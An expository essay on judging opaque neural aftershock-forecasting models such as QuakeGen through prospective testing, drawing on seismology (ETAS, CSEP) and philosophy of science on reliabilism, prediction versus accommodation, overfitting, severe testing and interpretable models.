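# Prospective testing of opaque AI forecasts in high-stakes science

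## Opaque models, forecasts and the three kinds of test

Prospective testing checks a forecasting model by fixing its forecasts before the events happen and scoring them afterward. Seismologists, whose field has a long history of disputed prediction claims, adopted the method in the early 2000s. It is now also used on neural networks, which can score well on old data even when no one, including their builders, can explain how they produce their forecasts.

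A recent example is QuakeGen, a neural network for forecasting aftershocks that Zhu (2026) introduced in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*. It uses the earthquakes recorded before and just after a large one (the mainshock) to generate maps of aftershocks for periods from three hours to thirty days. Zhu tested it on 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025 against the Reasenberg–Jones model, the statistical method behind the public aftershock advisories of the United States Geological Survey (USGS). QuakeGen did better on three measures of location at every forecast length, and on a fourth at all but the longest. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake at Noto, Japan, on 1 January 2024, the aftershocks fell along a band about 150 kilometers long, running northeast to southwest. QuakeGen's maps had that shape, while the Reasenberg–Jones forecast was a broad circular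 area around the epicenter.

Suppose a developer offers a model like this to an agency that advises the public. Whether the agency may rely on it depends on what exactly nobody can explain about the model, and on how much the agency can infer from its score on past earthquakes.

### What is opaque, and to whom

An opaque model is one whose users cannot trace or explain how its inputs lead to its forecasts. The usual starting point is a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which Durán and Formanek (2018) analyze in *Grounds for Trust*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. Durán and Formanek add that this can happen because the person has no access to the steps or because they cannot check them all in any reasonable time. QuakeGen is opaque for the second reason. The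 network starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of 250 steps until a map of aftershocks remains. Zhu can inspect every number in the network and describe the training in a page or two, but no human can follow all 250 steps and explain why the map has a cluster in one place and not in another.

Besides complexity, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists lack of technical skill and secrecy as sources of opacity. Its example of secrecy is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, and an agency that lacks skill can hire experts, but neither helps with a large neural network, whose complexity makes it opaque to everyone.

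Not knowing how a model works is easy to confuse with not knowing the mechanism, the causal process in the world that produces the event, but either can occur without the other. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighborhoods, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. Anyone can follow every move, and the board ends up segregated. But showing that preferences like these had segregated any actual city took separate evidence, which came years later and was limited. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it, more than opacity, keeps people from understanding a phenomenon through a model.

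Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this misdescribes machine learning. Such models are empirically grounded from the start because they learn from observations, but their users don't know the causes behind the dependencies the models have found. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The term seems to fit QuakeGen better, since the model learned from 2.2 million recorded earthquakes but doesn't explain why rock fails where it does.

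Good forecasts would not supply that account either. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when a model learns from many indirect measurements, incompatible mechanisms can produce practically the same relationships across the observed data, so predictive success is weak evidence that anyone has found the right mechanism. The agency can learn from a test whether the forecasts are any good, but it would be a mistake to expect the test to explain earthquakes.

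### Prediction, forecast and early warning

An earthquake prediction names a time, a place and a magnitude. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, give the example of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake striking San Francisco on 15 June 2025 at 10:30 in the morning. A forecast attaches a probability to a window of time, a region and a range of magnitudes: a 30% chance, say, of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the Los Angeles region within ten years. The window can be as short as a day and the region as small as a city. (In USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* the word "forecast" mostly means the short-term kind that follows a large earthquake, and long-term chances go by the name of "probabilities". Researchers who test models tend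 to use "forecast" for both.)

According to the USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Zhang and colleagues count a few notable successes, but many seismologists attribute these to luck because so many other attempts failed.

QuakeGen produces forecasts, which are harder to prove wrong than predictions. For each mainshock, it generates 100 possible futures. Their average gives the expected number of aftershocks in each cell of a map, and their spread indicates the uncertainty. A prediction that an earthquake will strike San Francisco on a particular morning is wrong if none occurs. But a forecast of a 30% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake in Los Angeles within ten years may be right whether or not the earthquake happens, so judging such probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

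Early warning differs from forecasting because it begins only after an earthquake has started. PreventionWeb describes ShakeAlert, the USGS system for California, Oregon and Washington. Seismometers detect the first waves from a fault, computers estimate the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out at close to the speed of light, much faster than the damaging waves. People farther away get between a few seconds and a little over a minute of warning.

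### Earthquake statistics and the ETAS model

Models and tests both use a catalog, the official list of recorded earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. Instruments miss small earthquakes, so every catalog has a magnitude of completeness, above which it records nearly every event. Better instruments lowered this threshold in southern California from 3.25 to 1.8, according to *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024), a collection of California data sets for comparing neural networks with standard models. The threshold rises sharply for some hours after a large earthquake, when the shaking hides small aftershocks.

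Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, estimated the threshold for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. Alim grouped the earthquakes into steps of 0.1 magnitude and found the most events at about 4.3. Earthquakes should become more numerous as magnitude decreases, so a falling count below that point means that the network is missing some. Adding a standard correction of 0.2 raised the estimate to 4.5. An earlier version of the study had used all 1,607 events down to magnitude 3.0, and 885 of them were below the threshold.

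Small earthquakes ought to be more numerous because of the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number $N$ of earthquakes of at least magnitude $M$ to the magnitude:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

Here $a$ reflects how active the region is, and $b$ is usually close to 1, which means that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Stockman and colleagues' training data for southern California contain 128,265 events of magnitude 2 or more and 12,426 of magnitude 3 or more, a ratio of 10.3. The rule is approximate, and Alim's catalog gave a $b$ of 1.42, which makes earthquakes about 26 times rarer per unit. Tests therefore have the fewest examples of the earthquakes people most want to know about. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's page *Earthquake Prediction* gives a worldwide average of about 17 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or larger.

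Aftershocks follow a second regularity, the Omori–Utsu law. Their rate falls roughly in proportion to $1/(t+c)^p$, where $t$ is the time since the mainshock, $c$ is a short delay and $p$ is near 1. Ten days after a mainshock, aftershocks are about a tenth as frequent as they were after one day.

The epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, combines these regularities and lets every earthquake, however small, trigger others. It gives the rate $\lambda$ of earthquakes, per unit of time and area, at time $t$ and place $x$:

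$$\lambda(t,x) = \mu + \sum_{i:\,t_i<t} g(t-t_i,\; r_i^2,\; m_i)$$

The background rate $\mu$ stands for earthquakes that no earlier earthquake in the catalog triggered. The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, and each contributes an amount $g$ that depends on the time elapsed since it struck, its squared distance $r_i^2$ from the place in question and its magnitude $m_i$. In the version that Stockman and colleagues use,

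$$g(t,r^2,m) = \frac{k\,e^{a(m-M_c)}\; e^{-t/\tau}}{(t+c)^{1+\omega}\,\left(r^2 + d\,e^{\gamma(m-M_c)}\right)^{1+\rho}}$$

where $M_c$ is the magnitude of completeness. (The $a$ here is not the $a$ of the Gutenberg–Richter law.) The factor $k\,e^{a(m-M_c)}$ sets how many aftershocks an earthquake produces, with larger ones producing exponentially more. The term $(t+c)^{1+\omega}$ is the Omori–Utsu decay, and $e^{-t/\tau}$ brings the triggering to an end after a long time. The last bracket makes aftershocks rarer with distance, at a steepness set by $\rho$, and $d\,e^{\gamma(m-M_c)}$ spreads the aftershocks of larger earthquakes over a wider area. Nine numbers, fitted to a region's catalog, specify the whole model.

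ETAS is transparent in a way that QuakeGen is not. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) contrasts deep networks with models in which most variables and parameters each represent some element of the phenomenon, and ETAS is close to being such a model. But it doesn't specify how one earthquake triggers another. Seismologists derived its terms from decades of observed regularities, and the formula is compatible with triggering both by a lasting change of stress in the rock and by passing seismic waves.

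The transparency of ETAS also makes its weaknesses easy to locate. Its formula uses distance but not direction, so each earthquake contributes a circular patch, and the outline of the fault appears only after enough aftershocks have occurred along it. QuakeGen exploits this gap. Alim found a different weakness in a version of ETAS that forecasts weekly counts for large map cells. Over 144 test weeks, the model forecast 0.72 cases of a cell having three or more earthquakes in a week, but six occurred, 8.3 times as many. With the incomplete catalog down to magnitude 3.0, the ratio was only 2.8, so a carelessly chosen threshold would have hidden most of the problem.

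### Retrospective, pseudo-prospective and prospective tests

The definitions in use come largely from the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network that began in California in 2007 and tests earthquake models under rules agreed in advance. The 2018 paper *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues) reports that the network's four testing centers had by then taken on more than four hundred models and model versions.

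The three kinds of test differ in how much the modeler could have seen before fixing the forecast. Zhu's global data set of 2,126 mainshock sequences from 1990 to 2025 can illustrate all three.

A retrospective test scores a model on past events that the modeler could have seen. If Zhu scored QuakeGen on the 2,046 sequences from 1990 to 2023, the test would be retrospective, since the network trained on those sequences and might partly be reproducing them. A bad result is informative even when a good one is not, because a forecast that cannot account for the earthquakes already on record is flawed, unless the fault lies in the older data, which may be of lower quality. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) applied a retrospective test to eighteen five-year forecasts for Italy whose prospective test had begun on 1 August 2009.

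In a pseudo-prospective test the events are also past, but the model receives only data from before each of them. Zhu trained on the years through 2023 and scored the model on the 80 mainshocks of 2024 and 2025. Zhu calls the test set "strictly prospective", but by CSEP's definition it is pseudo-prospective, because the paper dates from July 2026, when all 80 sequences had long been public. Although the network never trained on Noto, its designer could have known how that sequence unfolded. The designer also had to choose the map grid, the scaling constants and the 1.6 hours of early aftershocks that the network reads before it forecasts. A pseudo-prospective test does not prevent a modeler from trying several settings and keeping those that do best on the test years. Zhu may well not have done this, but the published score would look the same either way. The score is therefore a good reason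 for the agency to test QuakeGen prospectively, but a poor substitute for that test.

For example, *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026) reports that the published code for QuakeGPT, another neural network for earthquakes, used the test data to choose which version of the network to keep.

A prospective test scores the model on events that happen after the forecast has been fixed. Zhu could freeze QuakeGen on 1 January 2027 and score it on the mainshocks that follow. The network could still use the first 1.6 hours of each new sequence, because a forecaster on the day would have the same information. But the procedure that turns inputs into forecasts must stay fixed. Nobody can tune a model, knowingly or not, to aftershocks that haven't happened yet. The drawback is the wait, since another 80 mainshocks would take about two years at the rate of 2024 and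 2025.

Zhang and colleagues also accept a delayed form, in which the scoring comes later but the model stays isolated from everything after the forecast date. Alim came close to this by fitting every model on data through 2023, freezing the analysis, and only then downloading the earthquakes of January 2024 to September 2026. The test was not fully prospective, since many of those earthquakes had probably happened before the freeze and large ones make the news. Even so, it exposed a failure that the earlier test had missed. A simple linear model of weekly counts had passed on the held-out final years of the old catalog, where it forecast 4.84 busy weeks and six occurred. On the new data, the overall level of its forecasts was far off, and Alim's test rejected it because a mismatch that large would occur about three times in a thousand if the model were right. Three predictions that Alim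 had written down before the download were also wrong.

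## Why a record of forecasts can justify trust without an explanation

Suppose Zhu freezes QuakeGen, and over the next two years the model outperforms its rival on 80 new mainshocks. The agency still cannot explain any of the maps. Whether it may rely on them depends on an old question in philosophy: can a person be justified in believing something because it comes from a reliable source, without knowing why the source is reliable?

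### Reliability without insight

Reliabilists think a record of forecasts can justify trust without an explanation. For the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek borrow his example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, today's cup is no guide to tomorrow's. This is true even if the drinker doesn't know how either machine works.

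Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. Since nobody can check every step of a large simulation, the evidence that it is reliable has to come from outside it. They name four sources: checks of the program against its equations and against observations, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, who doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable, they also want reasons for trusting each source. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. A public agency needs this stricter version. Even if QuakeGen is reliable, the agency has to be able to show why it relies on the model, which includes showing that the test was sound.

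*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. This definition has to change slightly for probabilities. A forecaster is reliable if the events it forecasts happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, and if its forecasts are more informative than those of a simpler rival.

Durán also warns that accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on identity photographs of about 1,850 people, some of them convicted or wanted criminals, to pick out the criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still denies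 that its output could justify believing that anyone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions unrelated to the shape of a person's mouth. Besides technical performance, Durán looks for links to established science and acceptance by a community that has debated and replicated the results.

This example is weaker evidence against forecasting records than it first appears. The labels existed before the network did, and Wu and Zhang never had it forecast anything, such as which people without convictions would later be convicted. An aftershock is also much better defined than criminality. But Durán is right that reliability is a tendency and a track record is only evidence of it. A run of good scores may be luck or depend on conditions that are about to change.

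Medicine has long accepted evidence that a treatment works without an explanation of why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilize mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Some treatments with persuasive explanations have failed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial in people at high risk of lung cancer early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not.

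Forecasting tests differ from drug trials in two ways. A drug trial can show that the drug causes the improvement because it assigns treatments at random, while a forecasting test shows only that forecasts match events. That is enough for the agency, which wants to anticipate aftershocks and cannot prevent them. The second difference is that a drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer may change a model after the test.

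### Why new data count for more than a fit to old data

A trial and a prospective test both produce their results after someone has made the claim. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates the evidence its author used to build it and predicts evidence its author did not use. They disagree about whether the difference matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds make it credible. If Keynes was right, QuakeGen gains nothing by forecasting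 first, because nobody can state the grounds for what the network has learned.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests what is missing from Keynes's account. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and turns out to be right about the first 99. The two lists are identical, but most people would bet on the 100th toss only in the second case. Someone who was guessing would get 99 tosses right with probability

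$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{99} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-30}$$

so even an observer who had thought it a trillion to one against anyone's having a reliable way to predict coins should now believe that this person has one. The first person's list fits the tosses equally well but provides no such evidence. Maher's point is that successful prediction is evidence about the method behind the forecast, and the method is what a reliabilist cares about.

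Marc Lange then changed the example so that the coin strictly alternates between tails and heads. In this version, the person who only watched seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted, since anybody can see the pattern. Prediction appears to matter most when observers can't see for themselves why the next case should resemble the earlier ones.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar view by way of statistics. A model overfits if it matches the random errors in its data along with the pattern, which improves its fit to the old data and worsens its predictions. Accommodation, they suggest, is a bad method only when it includes no guard against this. One guard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates a model's predictive accuracy as

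$$\log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A more flexible model fits better and pays for it with a larger $k$.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If an evaluator can calculate the criterion for both theories, it makes no further difference that Penny predicted some of the data. But if the evaluator doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit, while Annie's good fit provides no such reason in her case.

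ETAS has nine fitted parameters, so its penalty is nine. A network with a million adjustable weights would have a penalty of a million, which would rule it out almost regardless of how well it predicted. Yet some networks fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that this "benign" overfitting is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. However philosophers resolve the puzzle, the agency cannot tell by counting parameters whether QuakeGen has overfitted. It is in the same position as the evaluator who cannot see what Penny and Annie did, so the model's opacity makes its successful predictions more important as evidence.

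### One hundred useless models

Overfitting can also occur without any fault in a single model, if a developer tries many models and keeps the best. Suppose a developer has 100 variants of a network, none of which has any skill. The developer tests each on past earthquakes at the 5% level, meaning that a useless model passes by luck one time in twenty. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 100 fail is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and so

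$$\Pr(\text{at least one passes}) = 1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 0.994$$

On average five variants will pass. The developer can publish one of them and truthfully report that it did significantly better than chance. But if the developer then freezes that variant and tests it on earthquakes that have not yet happened, its earlier luck does not help, and it passes with probability 0.05.

The protection depends on freezing one variant. If a developer enters every variant that passed on the old data, the probability that at least one will pass again is about 0.22. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, does the same calculation for 20 tests and gets 0.64. Mayo also describes the Bonferroni correction, which needs no new data and divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 100 variants would then have to pass at the 0.05% level, and the chance of any false pass would fall to just under 5%.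 But this works only if the developer reports how many variants there were, and someone who has adjusted a map grid or a scaling constant for months may not know.

In the late 1940s William Sewell ran 460 significance tests on the relation between children's personalities and how their parents had handled nursing, weaning and toilet training. Eighteen results were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 23 or so expected by chance alone. Eleven of the eighteen were in the direction that the Freudian theories of the day implied. Sewell reported that the results did not support the theories, but a less scrupulous researcher could have published only the eleven favorable ones.

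A single pass on a prospective test is far better evidence of skill than a pass after a search through past data, but it can still leave the agency with substantial doubt. Suppose 1,000 developers each submit one frozen model, and 100 of the models have real skill. If the test passes 80% of the skilled models and 5% of the useless ones, 80 skilled models and 45 useless ones pass. The chance that a passing model has skill is then 64%, up from 10% before the test, and more than a third of the passing models are useless. If every developer had instead searched 100 variants on past data, practically all 1,000 would have found one that passed, and the chance would still be 10%.

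### Severe tests

In Mayo's view, the search is harmful because it leaves the test unable to expose a bad model. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have revealed the claim's flaws if it had any. The claim must agree with the data, and such close agreement must be improbable if the claim is false. Even if all 100 variants were useless, at least one was almost certain to agree with the past data, whereas the frozen variant, if useless, had a 95% chance of failing. Rubin (2025) lists data dredging, cherry-picking and selective reporting among the practices that can make a test less severe.

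Using data to form a claim does not always weaken the data as evidence for it. A teacher who reports a class's mean test score has derived the claim from the scores, but the claim could hardly fit them if it were false. When police search a DNA database for the source of a sample, each person who doesn't match makes the eventual match stronger evidence, because somebody certainly left the sample. But a search through forecasting models can find one that fits the data well even when none of them has any skill.

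Many Bayesian statisticians reject Mayo's requirement. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis made them, so the number of other hypotheses the researcher tried is irrelevant. Mayo replies that searching through hypotheses produces false Bayesian results as readily as false significance tests. A chance result 2.5 standard deviations from the expected value is around 20 times as likely under the best-fitting alternative as under no effect, so someone who began with even odds would give the alternative a probability of around 95%. Bayesians can respond that a hypothesis found by searching should have started with much lower odds. This dispute matters less for the agency, because testing a single frozen model on new earthquakes involves no selection among hypotheses.

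Contrary to the usual view, Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that it can be better for a theory to come after the data, because the data are then less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Such tampering is a real worry in any test where the forecaster also collects the results. In CSEP's experiments, as Schorlemmer and colleagues explain, the observations come from authoritative sources that everyone agreed on in advance, and neither the modelers nor the testers may reinterpret them.

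A test may be severe for one claim but not for another. Mayo discusses two hypotheses about swans, that all of them are black and that 90% are white. If 30% of the swans in a sample are white, the second hypothesis wins overwhelmingly, because a single white swan refutes the first, but it is still badly wrong. Likewise, QuakeGen could beat the Reasenberg–Jones model on every measure and still put far too many aftershocks in the wrong places. Beating a rival is a severe test of the claim that the model is better than that rival. To find out whether the model's probabilities can be trusted, the agency has to compare them with what happens.

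### Errors that a model's own uncertainty does not cover

A probabilistic forecast already allows for some kinds of error. Aleatory variability is chance variation in nature. If a model correctly forecasts an average of three aftershocks, there may still be one or six. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of how the system works, for example when a seismologist can't tell whether the right average is two or four. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, call a mistake in how the model represents the system and these uncertainties an "ontological error". Widening the forecast to allow for known doubts will not reliably cover such a mistake, because the modeler does not know it is there, but comparing the forecast with observations can expose it.

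Alim's test of ETAS may be a case of this. The model's expected number of busy weeks was 0.72, and six occurred. If busy weeks were independent, chance alone would produce six or more about once in ten thousand such tests. Doubt about the parameters might justify doubling the expected number to 1.44, but the probability of six or more would still be only about 0.4%. More likely, something in the model's form was wrong, such as its treatment of how earthquakes cluster.

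QuakeGen's 100 possible futures can have the same problem, because their spread depends on what the network has learned. If it has learned something false, all 100 may be wrong. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues find a similar weakness in running a weather or climate model many times from slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as probabilities. This accounts for uncertainty about the starting point, but if the model is nonlinear and its structure is even slightly wrong, the probabilities can be seriously misleading.

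Marzocchi and Jordan favor checking the forecast as it stood before the data arrived, which statisticians call prior predictive checking. Fitting the model to the new data and then checking whether the data look typical of the fitted version is a less severe test, because the fitting may absorb the error that the tester is looking for. For Marzocchi and Jordan, validation means finding out whether a model reproduces the natural process well enough to be reliable for some useful purpose, such as long-term earthquake forecasting, and they do not expect a model that passes to be true.

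### The case for interpretable models

Some critics think the agency should not consider an opaque model at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose form is either simple enough for users to follow or consistent with what is known about the field. Rudin also argues that, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, which undercuts the usual defense that opaque models are more accurate.

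Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, which requires more than 130 items of information. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned model that has three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS's longer form also creates more opportunities for mistakes, since if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

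Interpretability may improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Larger gains came from models the team could read, because these revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and adding a second, simpler one to explain it. Nobody would need the original if the simple model always agreed with it, but if the two agree only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user can't tell which.

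An earthquake catalog is the kind of structured data on which Rudin expects simple models to do well, which gives the agency a serious reason to doubt that it needs QuakeGen. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Both rules require measuring performance, and a prospective test is the most trustworthy way to do that. The agency should use ETAS if it forecasts new earthquakes as well as QuakeGen does, but even the stricter rule would permit QuakeGen if ETAS did clearly worse.

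One of Rudin's cautionary examples supports testing at least as much as interpretability. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from BreezoMeter's proprietary model. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin contrasts this model with the Environmental Protection Agency's free and "vigorously-tested" index.

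Preferring interpretable models can do harm when they are less accurate. Patients may go undiagnosed, or an agency may send its inspectors to the wrong side of a city. But a somewhat less accurate model might still lead to better decisions if its users understood it well enough to notice when to overrule it. Which model leads to better decisions depends on the size of the accuracy gap and on what people do with the forecasts, so the question can't be settled by argument.

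### What a good record leaves open

Even a perfect prospective record would cover only the earthquakes that happened during the test. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It was reportedly accurate for patients in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to the local clinicians' judgment. Two years of ordinary mainshocks might not include a magnitude 9 earthquake, and a neural network can fail badly outside its training range. The agency can trust the model only for the kinds of earthquake in the record, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. ETAS has no record for untested conditions either, but it has the advantage that a seismologist can read off what its formula implies for a magnitude 9 and consider whether that is plausible.

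A good average score can also hide failures in a minority of cases. QuakeGen might do very well on 72 of 80 mainshocks and fail on the other eight, and on the day of an earthquake the agency would want to know whether the forecast was likely to be one of the failures. Breaking the scores down by region, depth or magnitude helps, provided the testers choose the groups beforehand. If they choose afterward, they can search through many subgroups, and with enough of them some will look good or bad by luck.

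But some causes of failure would not occur to anyone drawing up such a list. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. The network could keep scoring well until a hospital bought new equipment. The critics have the stronger argument here, because inspecting a model can reveal a fault before it causes harm, while a record of forecasts can reveal it only afterward. But inspection can find an error without explaining the whole model, so the agency can look for such faults and also test the forecasts.

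Models with equally good records may disagree about the next case. Suppose an agency tests two versions of the same network, trained from different random starting values, and both pass with the same score. After the next mainshock, one gives a 5% chance of a damaging aftershock near a certain town and the other gives 20%. Nothing in their records favors either number. The agency can see the disagreement in time to act on it, and it can combine the forecasts. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that combinations of earthquake models sometimes outperform every individual model and are never much worse than the best one, which nobody can identify beforehand. When transparent models disagree, seismologists can trace the disagreement to a particular term in a formula and look for evidence about that term. With two networks, they may have to wait for more earthquakes. Agreement between the networks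 would be only mildly reassuring, because both learned from the same catalog and may have the same gaps.

Rudin also argues that an opaque forecast is hard to combine with information the model lacks. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must adjust for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. Similarly, a seismologist who knew of a fault near the town could not tell whether QuakeGen's forecast already reflected it. The agency could test the forecast and the seismologist's adjustment as a single procedure on new earthquakes. This would show whether the adjustments help on average, but not whether a particular one was right.

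### Trusting a forecast and understanding earthquakes

These arguments don't require QuakeGen to provide any understanding of earthquakes. Sullivan's "link uncertainty" is an obstacle to such understanding, but someone who only wants to know where aftershocks are likely needs only evidence that the forecasts are good. Durán points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions accurately while misrepresenting how they move. People could rely on its tables to locate Mars while wrongly believing that Mars circled the Earth.

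Knowing how a model produces its forecasts would not by itself show what causes the outcomes it predicts. The rules of Schelling's checkerboard model were fully visible, but they did not explain segregation in a real city. Similarly, a neural network that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. The ranking correctly forecast who would die under existing practice. But if a hospital had concluded that asthma protects people and sent those patients home, some of them would have died.

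The agency could make the same mistake with a map. If QuakeGen has a good record, a cluster of expected aftershocks on the map is a reason to send building inspectors there first, but not yet a reason to believe that a hidden fault runs under the spot. The cluster may be a good reason to look for a fault, but the evidence for one would then come from instruments that seismologists installed there, and its strength would depend on their measurements, not on QuakeGen's record.

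## Stating a forecast so that it can fail

Before anyone can test QuakeGen on new earthquakes, Zhu and the agency must agree on what would count as a failure. Some of the best-known earthquake predictions ended in arguments over whether they had come true, because the forecasters had left out a date, a magnitude range or a rule for aftershocks. Supporters and critics filled in the missing detail differently once they knew which earthquakes had occurred.

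### What to fix before a test

Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* gives an example of a prediction that anyone could score. The prediction is that an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more will occur during 1996, Greenwich Mean Time, less than 20 kilometers deep, between latitudes 32.5 and 40 degrees north and longitudes 114 and 125 degrees west. The magnitude will come from the Harvard catalog and the location from a second named catalog, both as they stand on 1 July 1997.

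Each detail heads off a possible argument. A complete statement has to settle at least these points:

- The region, with its boundaries and depths, and which point of an earthquake must lie inside it. A large earthquake can break tens of kilometers of fault, so it may start outside the region and run into it.
- The time window, with a start, an end and a time zone. The forecaster also has to say whether the first qualifying earthquake ends the forecast or leaves it in force.
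- The magnitude range and the scale. ICEF (2011), an international commission that advised Italy after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, notes that seismologists first gave that earthquake a local magnitude of 5.8, while its moment magnitude was 6.3.
- The data source and the date on which testers will read it, since agencies revise their catalogs. The local magnitude of the L'Aquila earthquake later became 5.9.
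- Whether aftershocks count as targets and, if they don't, which procedure will remove them.
- What counts as a hit, a false alarm (an alarm with no earthquake) and a miss (an earthquake with no alarm). A forecaster who issues no alarm for a place may mean that nothing will happen there, or may have no opinion.
- How the forecast may change during the test. Jackson suggests fixing the rules for updating in advance and letting a computer apply them to preliminary data.

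According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, participants in CSEP's experiments agree on the test area, its division into cells and magnitude bins, the input data and the scores. Each modeler must then submit a forecast with "zero degrees of freedom". A test of QuakeGen would also need a definition of a mainshock, because the network runs only after one. If Zhu or the agency could decide later which sequences qualified, either could drop the embarrassing ones.

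### How often luck succeeds

A prediction can be perfectly clear and still too easy. Earthquakes that fit Jackson's example occur about 1.5 times a year, so the prediction would probably have come true whatever theory lay behind it. If earthquakes occur at random at an average rate $r$, the probability of at least one in a time $t$ is

$$p_0 = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

which gives 78% for Jackson's example.

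Suppose a forecaster issues a 30-day alarm for a region that has 12 qualifying earthquakes a year. The expected number in 30 days is $12 \times 30/365 \approx 0.99$, so the alarm has a 63% chance of succeeding by luck. If the forecaster widens the area until it has 24 qualifying earthquakes a year, the chance rises to 86%. In a smaller area with one a year, the chance would be 8%, and a success would be worth some attention.

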